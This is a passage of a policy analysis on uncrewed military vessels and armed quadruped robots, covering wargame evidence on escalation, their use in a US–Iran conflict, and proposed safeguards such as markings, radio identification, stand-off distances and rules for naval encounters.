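Lin-Greenberg tested part of this argument in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played versions of the same crisis in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone generally chose milder responses. In his survey experiments, respondents were also less supportive of forceful retaliation when nobody was aboard.

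The comparison is useful because the rest of the crisis stays the same, which rarely happens in real disputes. But the aircraft were remotely piloted, so the players could assume that a person had chosen the flight path. If a USV's own software had steered it towards a warship, the players would also have had to decide whether the owner intended the approach.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, looked more directly at autonomy through a wargame in which the forces had widespread AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by setting their machines to act more freely. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter an adversary better than uncrewed ones, because putting people in danger shows greater commitment.

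Those findings conflict with Lin-Greenberg's less than they may appear to, because he studied how people respond to losing a machine when they have time to think, while the RAND game included machines that could respond before people had that time. An unarmed Saildrone under tow is closer to his case, and an automatic gun on a USV is closer to RAND's.

Planners can use a wargame to find a chain of decisions they had overlooked, but not to estimate how often that chain would occur at sea. Each game is a single run of events, and its designers decide how fast the machines react and what they misinterpret. Players also know that nobody will die and that no voters are watching.

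Comparing games helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose six of ten teams retaliate after losing a crewed aircraft, and three of another ten retaliate after losing a drone. If the type of aircraft made no difference, randomly dividing the same 20 teams into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 18 percent of the time. Surveys can reach far more people, but most respondents have no experience of deciding between responses such as a diplomatic protest and a missile strike.

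### What the war with Iran adds

The strike on Bandar Abbas is weak evidence on whether uncrewed boats make escalation more likely, because the United States and Iran were already fighting. The three Corsairs were also part of a much larger attack, so nobody could tell which part of any Iranian retaliation was a response to them. On the same day, American forces used fighter aircraft, warships and aerial drones against air defences, coastal radars, missile sites and small boats, according to gCaptain. The use of fighter aircraft also suggests that avoiding risk to Americans was not the main reason for attacking.

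The war has made it more plausible that one side will mistake a surveillance boat for an attacking one and escalate. Within about five weeks, the United States used Corsair boats to rescue two soldiers and to attack a naval base. An Iranian officer who sees a Corsair approaching now has good reason to fear that it carries explosives, even if it is only taking photographs. American officers have similar grounds for suspicion, because Anadolu Agency notes that Iran and Yemen's Houthis have also used one-way attack vessels.

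The rescue is some evidence for the opposite case. Experts told the BBC, according to Anadolu Agency, that the Corsair could carry the aircrew while attracting less attention than the larger ships or aircraft usually sent. A big rescue force near the Strait of Hormuz could have become another target. Nobody can know how Iran would have responded to one, so the rescue shows that commanders now have this option, but not that using it prevented a fight.

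Seahawk's voyage may provide better evidence. Its carrier group was heading for the Middle East in October 2026 to give commanders more options if President Trump resumed strikes on Iran, a US official told Bloomberg (The Straits Times). If Iranian boats approach Seahawk, analysts could compare how the boats behave towards it and towards the group's crewed ships on the same days. The Navy would need to record both kinds of encounter in the same way, including the uneventful ones.

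### Competition over armed quadrupeds

No country has a general right to walk a robot across another's border, so four-legged robots raise fewer questions about passage and immunity. The concern in Washington has been that China might field armed ones first. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a 110-pound (50-kilogram) robot in Cambodia that fired an automatic rifle. A Chinese military spokesman said it could "serve as a new member in our urban combat operations".

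The House of Representatives responded the next month by adding language to the annual defence bill that required the Pentagon to assess the threat from "rifle-toting robot dogs used by China" (Shane, 2024, *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*). No member objected, but the House vote alone did not make the amendment law.

Asking for an assessment was a measured response to footage of an exercise. The danger is that legislators will treat such footage as proof that their country is behind. American forces had already tried arming these machines. In October 2023, seven months before the broadcast from Cambodia, Military Times published footage of Marines firing a rocket from a commercially available quadruped. A Chinese official could have cited that footage to request the same assessment of the United States.

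Each side can cite the other's trials as a reason to shorten its own testing. A legislator who wants to avoid this could ask for evidence of how many systems China has, their range and how they are controlled before funding a response, and require any American weapon to pass the same safety tests regardless of what China has shown on television. Governments have had to settle disputes over seizures at sea, but not yet over a legged robot.

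### Practical safeguards

A vessel should be marked with its owner's name, a notice that nobody is aboard and a way to reach its operator. The warning on the glider seized in 2016 was only in English. Adding the languages of nearby countries and a radio channel would cost little, though better wording might not have stopped a crew that had already heard the owner's demand. Markings are hard to read at night or from two miles away, so the vessel should also identify itself by radio when its mission permits.

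The IMO expects to allow an alternative to AIS that includes authentication from January 2028, which should make false identities harder to use. A commander who wants to hide a surveillance vessel could keep it from broadcasting its identity in open water but require it to identify itself once a warship comes within a set distance.

Operators at the control station need to be able to hear and answer bridge-to-bridge calls wherever their vessel goes. If they cannot answer within, say, 30 seconds, the boat could send a recorded message identifying it as uncrewed and giving its owner and the direction of its planned turn. The message should describe the boat as unarmed only if that is always true. Supervisors can test this by having another ship call without warning, then repeating the test with the satellite link off.

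A stand-off distance gives the other crew time to use that information. The minimum is the closing speed multiplied by the time the crew needs to identify the USV, call it and get an answer. If that takes ten minutes, a USV should come no closer than 2 nautical miles at a closing speed of 12 knots, or 5.8 nautical miles at 35 knots. A USV can therefore get closer without alarming anyone by slowing down. A navy worried that keeping its distance would concede a rival's claim to the water can avoid this by issuing the limit as an internal order on safe conduct near any warship.

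A general notice that uncrewed vessels are operating in a stretch of sea warns fishermen and makes a later claim of surprise less convincing, without publishing each boat's route. It may also help a rival find the vessels. After an incident, a direct line between commanders is more useful. The Pentagon said it would raise the 2016 seizure through an existing US–China arrangement for military talks on maritime safety.

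Explosive boats should also become harmless if their operator loses control of them. A 1907 convention requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of their owner losing control, and torpedoes to become harmless once they miss their target. *From technology to law* proposes similar rules for uncrewed vessels. A boat moving at 35 knots covers 35 nautical miles in an hour, so a navy could reasonably set a shorter limit. Disarming the warhead leaves the vessel afloat, where someone can recover it.

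Navies already have rules for tense encounters. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union forbade simulated attacks on each other's ships, such as aiming guns at them. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies including those of China and the United States adopted in 2014, provides standard signals and discourages similar behaviour. The code is voluntary, and Iran's navy was not among those that adopted it.

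Extending such rules to USVs requires care because the 1972 agreement defines a warship by its officer and crew, much as Article 29 does. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* calls for international agreements on legal status, which could take years. Two navies could act sooner by agreeing to treat each other's uncrewed vessels as ships for the purpose of safe conduct, while stating that this does not settle the question of immunity. They could ban high-speed runs straight at a ship, require a reply to radio calls, and set out how to return a vessel found adrift. Each operator would need a copy of those rules at the console and the authority to turn the vessel away without waiting for permission.
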